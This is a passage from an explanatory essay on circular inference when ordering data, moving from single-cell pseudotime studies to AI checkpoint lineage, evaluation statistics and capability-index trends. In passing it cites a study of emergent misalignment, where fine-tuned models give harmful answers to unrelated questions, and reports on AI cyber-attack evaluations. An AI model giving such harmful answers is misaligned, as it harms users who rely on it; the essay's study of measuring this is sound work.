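However, subsampling and shuffling don't stop double dipping. If a gene is pure noise but helped to set the order, that alone will link its activity to the order. Shuffling removes this link from the comparison results, so the original result still looks unusually strong. Neufeld and colleagues tried a slightly modified PseudotimeDE on simulated cells with no path, and its p-values were too small. This is compatible with Song and Li's good results, because the 1,000 changing genes in their simulations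 probably left each unchanging gene with little influence on the order.

*PseudotimeDE-fast* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the subsampling and shuffling with a direct test of whether a gene's activity is independent of the inferred order. The test compares cells in groups of four to detect any kind of dependence. For 10,000 simulated cells, it took about two minutes of processor time, over 24,000 times less than the original method. But a gene that helped set the order is not independent of it, even if its activity is pure noise. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that double dipping was relatively mild in their simulation because the signal was strong. Where it is a serious concern, they suggest adding a comparison with synthetic data.

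### Splitting the counts

One remedy is to find the order with half of the genes and test the other half along it, then swap the halves. This works statistically, but each half is tested along a different order. Dividing the cells instead doesn't work, because the test cells also need positions on the path, and these have to come from their own gene activity.

Neufeld and colleagues instead divide the counts, assigning each counted molecule at random to one of two tables. If a cell has eight molecules from a gene, five might go into the first table and three into the second. Both tables therefore include every cell and every gene. They use the first table to order the cells and the second to test the genes.

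This works fully only if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The two tables are then independent, and a count that is high by chance in the first is no more likely to be high in the second. Real counts often vary more than this. For an even split under a common model of the extra variation, the formula in Neufeld and colleagues' paper simplifies to

correlation between the two tables = *r* / (*r* + 2),

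where *r* is the extra variance divided by the mean. The correlation is about 0.05 when *r* is 0.1, 0.33 when *r* is 1, and 0.83 when *r* is 10. At high values of *r*, splitting is hardly better than double dipping. In the heart muscle data that Neufeld and colleagues analysed, most of the estimated values were below 1.

Splitting also leaves only half of the molecules in each table, which makes the order less accurate and roughly doubles the variance of each estimated effect. Both problems are worst when the sequencing was shallow and many counts are zero.

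*Molecular characterization of directly reprogrammed neurons from human fibroblasts* split its data evenly into two tables and used each table once for the ordering and once for the test. The study started the path at the fibroblasts, a kind of connective-tissue cell. This choice doesn't depend on a theory of development, because the experiment turned fibroblasts into neurons. The study also presents splitting as a way to cope with having only one replicate, but splitting can't do this. Both tables come from the same cells, so anything peculiar to that culture will appear in both.

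### An Alzheimer's study that tried to avoid circularity

Madduri, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Single-cell machine learning uncovers genetically anchored, cell-type specific programs of Alzheimer’s disease*, looked for a path from healthy to diseased cells in postmortem brain tissue. They ordered the cells separately within small groups of similar cells, using up to 2,000 of the most variable genes in each group. They chose the genes without looking at who had the disease, "to avoid circularity". This was sensible, because if they had chosen genes that differed between patients and healthy donors, the order would have tended to separate the two groups' cells automatically.

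But they used medical records to choose a starting cell from a donor with as few amyloid plaques and as little cognitive impairment as possible. They then tested whether pseudotime could distinguish donors with many plaques from those with few, and donors with an Alzheimer's diagnosis from those without. So the same information helped set the direction of the path and test it.

The measure of success was the probability that a random cell from an affected donor has a later pseudotime than a random cell from an unaffected one, where 0.5 is chance. In one group of oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres, the figure for plaques was 0.714. Some of this could come from the choice of start.

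Cells from one donor often resemble each other, so those closest to the start may come mostly from the starting donor. There were 24 donors with few plaques. If each contributed the same number of cells, and one donor's cells came first while all the others were in random order, the figure would be 1/24 + (23/24 × 0.5), or about 0.52, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random order. The choice of direction could matter more. If the two kinds of donor happen to lie towards opposite ends of the path, a start at one end might give 0.35 and a start at the other 0.65, and choosing a healthy start makes the higher figure more likely.

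One way to measure the combined effect would be to shuffle the medical records among the donors, choose a new start from the shuffled records, and repeat the whole analysis many times. Madduri and colleagues used a similar shuffle to check their separate models for predicting disease. They also repeated the pseudotime analysis on a second collection of brains, where the same group of oligodendrocytes scored 0.640 for plaques. The repeat makes a chance result less likely, but it followed the same design.

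Their ranking of genes is circular in a more familiar way. They found the principal component that best matched pseudotime and ranked the genes by their weight in it. The component and the pseudotime came from the same genes, so the ranking reflects how the cells were ordered and is not separate evidence that those genes change as the disease advances.

Even a perfect test would not show whether the path represents time. Each donor provided tissue only once, after death, so change over time is inferred by comparing different people, just as a space-for-time substitution compares different fields. Madduri and colleagues accept that their data cannot show whether a pattern of gene activity comes before the disease, develops with it or is a late reaction to it.

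### One snapshot, several histories

In *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots* (2018), Caleb Weinreb and colleagues explained why no statistical method can fully solve this problem from a snapshot alone. The number of cells in a given state depends on how quickly cells pass through it, but also on how many divide or die there. They expressed this as a balance:

∂*c*/∂*t* = −∇·(*c* **v**) + *Rc*.

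Here *c* is the density of cells in each state, **v** is their average velocity through the space of states, and *R* is the rate at which cells appear by division or arrive from elsewhere, minus the rate at which they die or leave. The left side is the change in density over time, and the term with **v** is the net flow of cells into a state from neighbouring ones. A snapshot shows *c* but not **v** or *R*.

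Suppose a tissue always contains 100 early cells, 200 middle cells and 100 late cells. Perhaps no cells divide or die on the way, and each spends twice as long in the middle stage as in the others. Or perhaps cells spend the same time in every stage, but each divides in two on entering the middle stage, and half of the resulting cells die on leaving it. Cells could also be moving from "late" to "early". These histories all produce the same counts, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1, and sequencing more cells won't change that.

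Weinreb and colleagues pointed out that cells might also move back and forth or in circles without altering the snapshot. They added that two cells with the same RNA might differ in some lasting way that sequencing doesn't measure, such as how their DNA is packed, and go on to become different types. To reach a single answer, researchers have to make assumptions, such as that the rates of division and death are known and that cells don't move in circles. When Weinreb and colleagues made such assumptions for blood-forming cells, their predictions agreed with earlier experiments on what those cells become.

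*Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model* also makes its assumptions explicit. It treats each cell's time and lineage as unknowns in a model of how gene activity changes. Anyone can examine the assumed pattern of change, but the estimated times still depend on it.

### Known times and inherited barcodes

The simplest outside check is to collect cells at known times. Elorbany and colleagues, whose data Neufeld and colleagues used, sampled cells seven times over 15 days as stem cells from 19 human cell lines turned into heart muscle or fibroblasts. If researchers compute pseudotime without using the collection day, they can see whether cells from later days lie further along the path. This tests the direction and rough order but not the order of individual cells, because a slow cell on day five may be less developed than a fast one on day three. Cells from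 the same day may also look alike because a laboratory processed them together.

Song and Li ask whether researchers with samples from several dates should simply test how gene activity changes between those dates. They do not settle whether real time or pseudotime is more relevant to biology, since cells of the same age can be at different stages.

For cell division, researchers can measure a cell's stage directly. They add fluorescent proteins whose glow depends on the stage, and record the glow before sequencing destroys the cell.

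DNA barcodes record which cells share an ancestor. Researchers insert a different short DNA sequence into each starting cell, often with a virus. A cell copies its barcode when it divides, so all its descendants inherit it. If the cells also copy the barcode into RNA, sequencing can reveal both a cell's family and its gene activity. Researchers can then sequence some members of a family early and let the others grow. Sequencing destroys the early cells, but their relatives show what such cells become.

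Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues did this with blood-forming cells from mice in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation* (2020). The results partly supported pseudotime, because families moved along it at a steady and consistent pace. But the team also found two routes to the white blood cells called monocytes, and cells committed to a fate earlier than the leading snapshot methods detected. Sister cells also shared tendencies towards particular fates that were not visible in their RNA, the kind of hidden difference that Weinreb and colleagues had warned of in 2018.

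Barcodes show which cells share an ancestor, but not every state the ancestor passed through. The method also relies on related cells being similar enough for one to stand in for another, and two unrelated cells may occasionally receive the same barcode.

Nobody could have added barcodes to the brains in the Alzheimer's study. Mutations that arise when cells divide are a natural record of descent, but most neurons stop dividing before birth, so their record would cover only the brain's development, decades before the disease began.

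## Model checkpoints and fine-tuned versions

AI developers can copy a model as often as they like during training and test each copy years later, whereas biologists destroy a cell when they measure it. A language model consists of millions or billions of numbers called weights. In training, a program gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts that text (the loss), and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Each change is one training step, and a saved copy of the weights is a checkpoint.

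Within a single training run, step numbers give the order, direction and spacing of the checkpoints. They don't depend on any theory about how models improve, so they provide an independent timeline for testing such theories. However, researchers often have checkpoints without step numbers, or from several runs whose step numbers don't correspond.

### Where step numbers are missing or misleading

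A checkpoint's step number is easily lost when someone downloads the file and renames it. Outsiders may know a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, only by a product name that covers several versions.

A step number can also be ambiguous. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model whose checkpoint at step 3,009 was corrupt. The developers started the next run from step 2,909 instead, so the logs of both runs cover the hundred steps in between. A file labelled only "step 2,950" could have come from either run.

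Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on narrower material. Suppose they fine-tune one copy of a base model on medical texts and another on legal texts. The base model comes before both, but neither copy is an earlier stage of the other, even if the developers saved one first. The models form a tree, which gives only a partial order.

Merging makes checkpoints harder to order, because developers can average the weights of several checkpoints into one model. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) started several branches from one checkpoint and merged checkpoints along each branch. An average of the checkpoints from steps 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 has no single step number, and a model merged from two branches has two parents.

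Even when step numbers are accurate, two models at the same step may have reached different stages of learning. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained models of six sizes from three random starts. The step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between starts, although models always learned easy tasks early and hard ones late.

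Public records often don't show where a model came from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) analysed more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. About 60 per cent had no useful description of their origin. From a sample of the rest, the paper estimated that fewer than half named the model's direct parent.

### Four checkpoints in two orders

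Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that an unwanted behaviour never falls during training. A run has four checkpoints:

| Step | Skill score | Rate of the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 55 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 6% |
| 4,000 | 60 | 12% |

If the step numbers are missing and the researcher sorts the files by skill, the rates rise without a break, from 2 to 6, 9 and 12 per cent. In training order, the rates are 2, 9, 6 and 12 per cent. The fall from 9 to 6 per cent, between steps 2,000 and 3,000, contradicts the claim of an unbroken rise.

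Sorting the checkpoints by skill hid the fall in the behaviour because skill fell at the same time. If the two always rise and fall together, sorting by skill will hide every fall, however many checkpoints the researcher adds.

The skill order still supports the conclusion that the more skilled checkpoints show more of the behaviour. As with Petrie's four groups of jars at Gurob, a perfect match would happen by chance only once in 24 times, so this is fair evidence of an association. The association could matter to a developer choosing which checkpoint to release, but it doesn't show how the behaviour changed during training.

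The step order can support a claim about change, but only for this run and only if the measurements are precise enough. If the researcher tested each checkpoint on 100 prompts, the difference between 9 and 6 per cent is less than one standard error and could easily be noise. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 2.6 standard errors. The behaviour could also have fallen and recovered unnoticed between two saved checkpoints.

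A model's skill can fall during training. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy fell from 50.04 per cent at step 600 to 46.45 per cent at step 800 and 45.11 per cent at step 1,396. Sorting these three checkpoints from least to most accurate would reverse their chronological order.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) addresses the same problem in selecting checkpoints from before a sudden jump in accuracy. Accuracy sometimes dropped back below the 95 per cent threshold long after the jump, so selecting by accuracy alone would have misclassified some late checkpoints as early ones. The researchers therefore used the first time each run crossed the threshold as the cutoff.

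*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that models learn skills in a predictable sequence, usually mastering the parts of a task before the whole. It tracked when models from four families first reached fixed levels of accuracy on a set of tasks. The sequences were similar across 45 pairs of models, with a correlation of 0.81. This is evidence for the theory because the order of the checkpoints was already known. Someone who sorted unlabelled checkpoints by assuming that simple skills come first, then cited the resulting order as evidence for the theory, would repeat Morgan's mistake.

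### Lining up runs by loss

Researchers sometimes compare runs that learn at different speeds by matching checkpoints on loss instead of training step. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested how well prediction error, which the loss measures, accounts for a model's agreement with human word choices.

He fitted the relationship on several sizes and checkpoints of one model family. Without refitting, it predicted the agreement for checkpoints from a second family and for five other models, with a correlation of 0.76. This supports the claim that models which predict equally well agree with people to a similar degree, whatever their step numbers, but it doesn't show that they went through the same stages.

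Models with equal losses can make different errors. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) makes this point with a simple model in which the loss is

*L* = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² + … + *r*ₙ²) / 2*n*,

where each *r* is the error on one example. With two examples, errors of 3 and 4 give a loss of 6.25, and so do errors of 5 and 0. The first model is wrong on both examples and the second on only one. The paper still recommends comparing models at matched loss, because otherwise a difference may only reflect how far each has been trained, but it warns that matching doesn't make their internal states the same.

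Loss may also rise after falling. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), the smoothed loss of a model with 70 million weights reached its minimum at step 50,345 and then rose. A checkpoint from before the minimum can therefore have the same loss as one from long after it.

Skill may stop improving even when loss keeps falling. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) trained agents that learn by predicting what will happen in their environment. In one set of eight runs with identical code, the agents' performance dropped sharply in five, while validation loss generally kept falling. Matching one of those five runs to a healthy one by loss would pair agents that perform very differently.

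*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) plotted unwanted behaviour against loss for models that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrow material such as risky financial advice. Harmful answers mostly became more common as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. This supports a link between loss and the behaviour, but one would still have to plot the behaviour by training step to find out whether it ever fell during training.

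Researchers can also match checkpoints by their internal activity. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) did this for two runs of a small model, each with 154 checkpoints, and found a coherent correspondence between them. The step numbers were available to check the result, but the study presents the matching only as a proof of concept.

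### Reconstructing which model came from which

When no record shows which models were trained from which, researchers can try to infer it. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) compared the outputs of 111 open and 45 closed models and built a family tree from their similarities. The tree reproduced known relationships satisfactorily. But it has no root, so it doesn't show which end is earlier, just as Petrie couldn't tell which end of his sequence of graves was earlier from their similarities alone. It also places models only at the tips of its branches, so it can't show one model as the ancestor of another.

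Knowing the base model solves much of this problem, because it fixes the direction of every link in a tree of related models. If nobody knows the base, researchers need another rule for deciding which of two linked models is the parent.

Horwitz and colleagues found such a rule in the weights. Their method, MoTHer, works like this:

1. Measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models. A parent and its child tend to be close.
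2. Calculate the kurtosis of the weights in each layer, and add up the layers. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the weights' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few weights lie very far from the rest.
3. Use the kurtosis to decide which model in each pair is more likely to be the parent.
4. Find the directed tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links that go against the expected direction.

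The third step works because kurtosis usually rises while a model learns from broad material and falls while it specialises. Horwitz and colleagues tried four statistics on fine-tuning runs whose order they knew, and only kurtosis changed consistently. On 105 image models with all their weights fine-tuned, MoTHer got both the position and the direction right for 94 per cent of the links.

Users of MoTHer have to specify which kind of training took place. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, Horwitz and colleagues reversed the rule because they regarded the later versions as more general, not more specialised. MoTHer then got all but one of the links right. If they had chosen the wrong label, the kurtosis rule would have mistaken children for parents. The rule also failed in fine-tuning runs whose learning rates were too high for the models to learn the task properly.

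MoTHer needs the weights, which outsiders can't get for closed models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses only the log-likelihood of a given answer, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, which some online services report. Fine-tuning on a task makes the answers in its training examples more probable, and Ogawa and colleagues expect a child model to inherit most of its parent's gains.

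For each possible parent and child, the TRACE-Edge method calculates how much the average log-likelihood changes on every task. The score is the largest gain minus either the second-largest gain or the size of the largest drop, whichever is bigger. A true parent should score well because the child differs from it by one round of fine-tuning, which produces a gain on one task.

Suppose developers fine-tuned a base model on maths to make model M, then fine-tuned M on translation to make model T. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

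| Possible parent → child | Change on maths | Change on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → M | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| M → T | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Base → T | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| T → M | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

TRACE-Edge chooses the tree with the highest total. The true chain from base to M to T scores 0.8, and the tree with both M and T as direct children of the base scores 0.7, so the method gets this case right.

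Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models to test TRACE-Edge. When they used the actual training examples, it identified the right parent in 74% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance for the smaller trees and 12.5% for the larger ones. Guessing that every model came directly from the base, a more demanding comparison, is right in 31.7% of cases. A tree based only on similarity between outputs, with the base model given, reached 62%.

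An outsider would often have only new examples of the same tasks. With these, TRACE-Edge fell to 0.558 and the similarity tree to 0.507. For trees that started from a base model with 8 billion weights, TRACE-Edge scored 0.233, below the 0.333 from guessing that every model came from the base.

These results also depend on information an outsider may not have. The user must know every task the developers used for fine-tuning and have every model in the tree, including intermediate ones. No model can be a merger of others. The main results also assume the user knows the base model. When Ogawa and colleagues estimated it instead, accuracy was 0.71 with the training examples and 0.475 with new ones.

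### A rule for direction cannot test itself

TRACE-Edge assumes that a child keeps most of what its parent learned. Suppose model T forgot much of its maths while learning translation, so that its maths gain over the base was only 0.1 instead of 0.5. The link from M to T would then score −0.1 and the link from the base to T would score 0.2, so TRACE-Edge would wrongly make T a direct child of the base.

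The method is therefore more likely to miss a parent when the child has forgotten a lot. If researchers used only the parent-child pairs it identified to conclude that fine-tuned models rarely forget, they would have excluded some of the strongest counterexamples. Similarly, a tree built with MoTHer can't test whether fine-tuning lowers kurtosis, because MoTHer uses that claim to decide which model is the child.

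Researchers can test either claim on models with a documented lineage, as both teams did. They can also use an inferred tree to test claims that don't depend on its rule for direction, as long as they allow for mistakes in the tree. For example, they could test whether models become more or less polite after fine-tuning, because MoTHer's rule doesn't directly imply either.

An unlabelled checkpoint from a known run may also contain evidence of its position. A language model has a lower loss on text it has recently trained on, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used this to check a reconstructed order of training text. Each released model's loss was about 0.30 lower on the batches that its own reconstructed order placed just before step 1,250 than on the batches that any other order placed there.

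Someone who knew the order of the text could use the same effect to estimate when a file was saved. This would help with the four checkpoints above, because the estimate wouldn't depend on skill or on the unwanted behaviour.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Knowing the order doesn't help much if the measurements are too few to reveal a change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint.

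AISI states which checkpoint is newer, so nobody has to infer the order from the scores. But according to Fisher's exact test, two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least as much as these did, in either direction, about 37 per cent of the time. The pair of success rates that best fits the results, 30 and 60 per cent, makes those results only about 2.5 times as probable as a shared rate of 45 per cent does. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

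The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists 0 of 10 for all other models. If those include the earlier checkpoint, combining the two simulations reduces the 37 per cent to about 7 per cent. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the number of completed attacks doesn't firmly establish that.

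Epoch AI distinguishes two checkpoints called Mythos Preview, an "early" one and a stronger "April" one, which Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. Because the two share a name, some people who compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint concluded that Mythos Preview was no better. Epoch AI thinks they were right about the early checkpoint, but not about the April one. The dates of AISI's reports don't show which checkpoint was tested, since Epoch AI identifies the one in the May report as the April version.

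### Records that make inference unnecessary

Developers can prevent most of these problems by saving a few short records with every checkpoint.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run name and step number | Order, direction and spacing within a run | How stages correspond between runs |
| Parent identifier | Which model or models this one came from | How much time passed between them |
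| File hash | Whether two files are identical, whatever their names | Which of two different files is older |
| Signed timestamp | A date by which the file already existed | How long it had existed before then |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A renamed copy keeps the same hash, so anyone with a list of hashes and step numbers can look up the copy's place in the training run. An outside service can create a signed timestamp by adding the date to the hash and signing both. The timestamp shows that the file is at least that old and stops the developer from backdating it later.

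If a new model's record includes its parent's hash, the record must be newer than the parent, because nobody can compute the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet. A merged model's record can list the hashes of all its parents. A developer could still name the wrong parent, so it also helps to keep the training data, settings and random seed that would let someone else repeat part of the run.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) shows how such checks work during training. Engineering problems split its run of 80,957 steps into seven segments. Each new segment started from the latest saved checkpoint and repeated some of the previous segment's steps, so the developers could compare hashes to confirm that the restart had reproduced them. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* first recorded a hash every 100 steps without saving the models, then repeated each run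 from its seed and saved only the selected checkpoints. If a hash differed from the first run's, the program stopped without producing a checkpoint.

Developers of closed models can publish checkpoint hashes and parent identifiers without releasing the weights. If Anthropic had done this for Mythos Preview, and every evaluator had quoted the hash of the checkpoint it tested, readers could have told which scores came from the early version and which from the April one.

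## Capability results across AI models

Models from different companies don't share a count of training steps, as checkpoints from one training run do. To find out how AI has changed over several years, researchers usually compare models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They know when companies released the models, so they start with better dates than Petrie had for his graves. But hardly any benchmark stays useful for the whole period, because early models score near zero on hard benchmarks and recent models score near the maximum on easy ones. A capability index avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into one estimated number for each model.

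### One number from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and the slope *α* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 2, a model scores 73 per cent when its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and 27 per cent when it is half a unit below.

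Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. Their program adjusts capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models link their benchmarks. The program uses no release dates or information about the amount of computation used in training.

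The scores leave the scale partly open. Adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* makes no difference, because the formula uses only the gap between them. Multiplying every slope by a non-zero number *k*, and dividing every *C* and *D* by it, makes no difference either:

*kα*(*C*/*k* − *D*/*k*) = *α*(*C* − *D*).

If *k* is −1, the order of the models reverses. The model with the most wrong answers now has the highest "capability", every slope is negative, and the formula fits equally well. Petrie's graves had the same problem of two mirror-image orders. Ho and colleagues solve it by fixing the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Because the slope is positive, a more capable model gets more WinoGrande questions right, which sets the direction of the scale without assuming anything about which models came first.

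For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The 20-point gap is therefore set by definition and can't count as evidence of progress. GPT-5 scored higher even before the rescaling, with 2.65 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.81 in the WinoGrande version. One unit on that original scale is worth about 24 points on the published one.

### The index plotted against release dates

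Because no dates were used to calculate the scores, a plot of the scores against release dates could have shown newer models scoring no better than older ones, or worse. That would have contradicted the theory that AI models are improving.

Later versions sometimes scored lower than earlier ones. The March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, and the May version scored 143.0. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 152.1, and Grok 4.3 Beta, released two months later, scored 149.2. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so these may not be real declines. But sorting the models by score would have hidden any decline, as it did with the four checkpoints.

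The overall rise is much too large to explain this way. In the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the lowest-scoring model from 2026 is 16 points above the highest-scoring one from 2023. Small new models that nobody tested might score lower, but the best models have still improved.

The pace is less certain. Ho and colleagues estimate a rise of 0.55 units a year since 2023 among models that set a record on release (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Including the sparser data from earlier years lowers the estimate to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46). Epoch AI's newest trend is 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The trend for other models, from March 2023 to February 2025, is 6 points a year.

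The difference between these two slopes doesn't establish that reasoning models caused the acceleration. It can't show when the acceleration began, because Epoch AI divided the models into two groups before fitting the lines. The division also depends partly on release date, because Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model. In July 2025 Alibaba released "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions of the same Qwen3 model, and both count as reasoning models under this rule. The Instruct version scored above GPT-4.5, the last record on the slower line, so dividing the models by type would extend that line and might change its slope.

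Ho and colleagues used a program to select the turning point, and it selected April 2024, about five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI had reported the same month in an earlier analysis, with growth rising from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The early date isn't strong evidence against the reasoning explanation either, because the program Ho and colleagues used also reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

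A better test is whether a curve fitted to early data predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on four measures of capability. On three of them, which mostly concern programming and mathematics, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, although several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, which comes from machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The evidence for an acceleration in programming and mathematics is therefore good, but it doesn't isolate the cause because, as Epoch AI notes, companies were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer during the same months.

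The trend can also be tested against future models, which could prove it wrong. Epoch AI predicts, with a 90 per cent interval, that a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027 will score between 166 and 176.

### Which date to use

A model has a date when its training ended, a date when the company's staff could first use it, a release date, and a date for each evaluation. These dates can put the same models in different orders.

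METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task each model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5.4 under 10 April 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under 15 April. The models were released in the opposite order according to Epoch AI, which dates Gemini's release to 19 February and GPT-5.4's to 5 March. Epoch AI's index gives Gemini 154.6 and GPT-5.4 156.5, so ordering the models by METR's updates instead of by release makes a rise in scores look like a fall.

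The delay can be much longer in academic research. If a team tests a 2024 model in 2025 and publishes in 2026, the result is evidence about a 2024 model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, uses the index to find the best model available on the date of each evaluation. It also points out that the months between a model's release and its evaluation don't measure how far the model was behind the best one available, because models released at the same time can differ greatly in capability.

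For some questions, the release date is the wrong one even when everybody agrees on it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want a common rule for recognising when AI has greatly accelerated AI research. Their rule compares a company's new model with an earlier one, at least three months older:

rate = (gain in index points) / (time between the two models).

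A company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times its normal rate. Anterola and colleagues would ideally use the date when a model became available internally, because a company can use it for research before selling it. Companies don't always publish that date, so the calculation may have to use the date of the model's release or safety documentation. Anterola and colleagues warn that a company could delay a release to stay under the threshold.

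They apply the rule to Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a rise of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the rate from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16.4 points a year, and well short of five times. If Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 40 days before its announcement but had Opus 4.5 only from its release, dating each model by when staff first had it would shrink the gap to 94 days and raise the ratio to 3.8, without changing either score.

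A constant delay between internal use and release would not change the slope, because every release date would shift by the same amount. If the delay instead grew by three months every year, a year of internal progress would take 15 months to appear publicly, so a public trend of 14 points a year would mean an internal trend of 17.5.

Public release dates are the right ones for studying how AI has affected the public, because most people can't use a model before then. Studying whether AI is accelerating research inside a company requires internal release dates.

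### Why a chart of record-setters always rises

Charts of AI progress often include only models that scored higher than all earlier ones, so they can't show a decline even if later models score lower.

Suppose 20 models have random scores with no trend. The first is a record automatically. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of records is

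1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

Deleting the other models typically leaves three or four points that rise from left to right. This rise would appear with or without progress, so by itself it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The number of records can still be informative. Epoch AI's list of about 230 models has 19 records, while random scores would give about 6, with a standard deviation of about 2. This calculation assumes that the scores are unrelated. Scores within a model family are related, but this is unlikely to explain so large an excess.

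A chart of record-setting models shows the best score available at each date and how quickly it has risen. This is useful to someone who wants to know what the most capable system could do, for instance because that system might be the most dangerous. The chart doesn't show how a typical model has changed or whether any company's models have got worse. It also favours scores that are too high by chance, since these are more likely to count as records.

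Such a chart shows the frontier only among models that outsiders have tested. Epoch AI's list has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored nine points above Claude Opus 4.6, which has 155 on Epoch AI's version. The two versions use different benchmarks, so the scores don't convert exactly, but Mythos Preview would probably have set a record in April 2026.

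### Traits that are already in the index

Suppose a researcher claims that hacking skill grows with general capability, and plots scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, against the index. Cybench is one of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used to build the index, so a high Cybench score itself raises a model's index somewhat. Similarly, a gene used to help order cells will seem to change along that order.

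In a simplified case of this effect, an index is the plain average of *n* unrelated, equally variable scores, and each score has a correlation of 1/√*n* with the average. The models in the data have about 7.4 scores each, so the correlation would be about 0.37 even if no general capability existed. For models with four scores, it would be 0.5.

The researcher should refit the index without Cybench, and without any other cybersecurity tests it contains, before making the comparison. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, so removing only one of several near-copies would leave much of the problem.

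Leaving out the benchmark doesn't rule out time as a common cause. Ho and colleagues found that capability accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's task lengths. This result avoids the circularity of the Cybench example because METR's tasks are not among the 38 benchmarks. But both measures rise over the years, so they would correlate even if they had little else in common. Comparing models released at about the same time would show how much of the relationship remains without that shared trend.

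### Two scores for the same model

Researchers test a model using a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, lets it use tools and manages the information in its context. The same model can score differently with a different harness.

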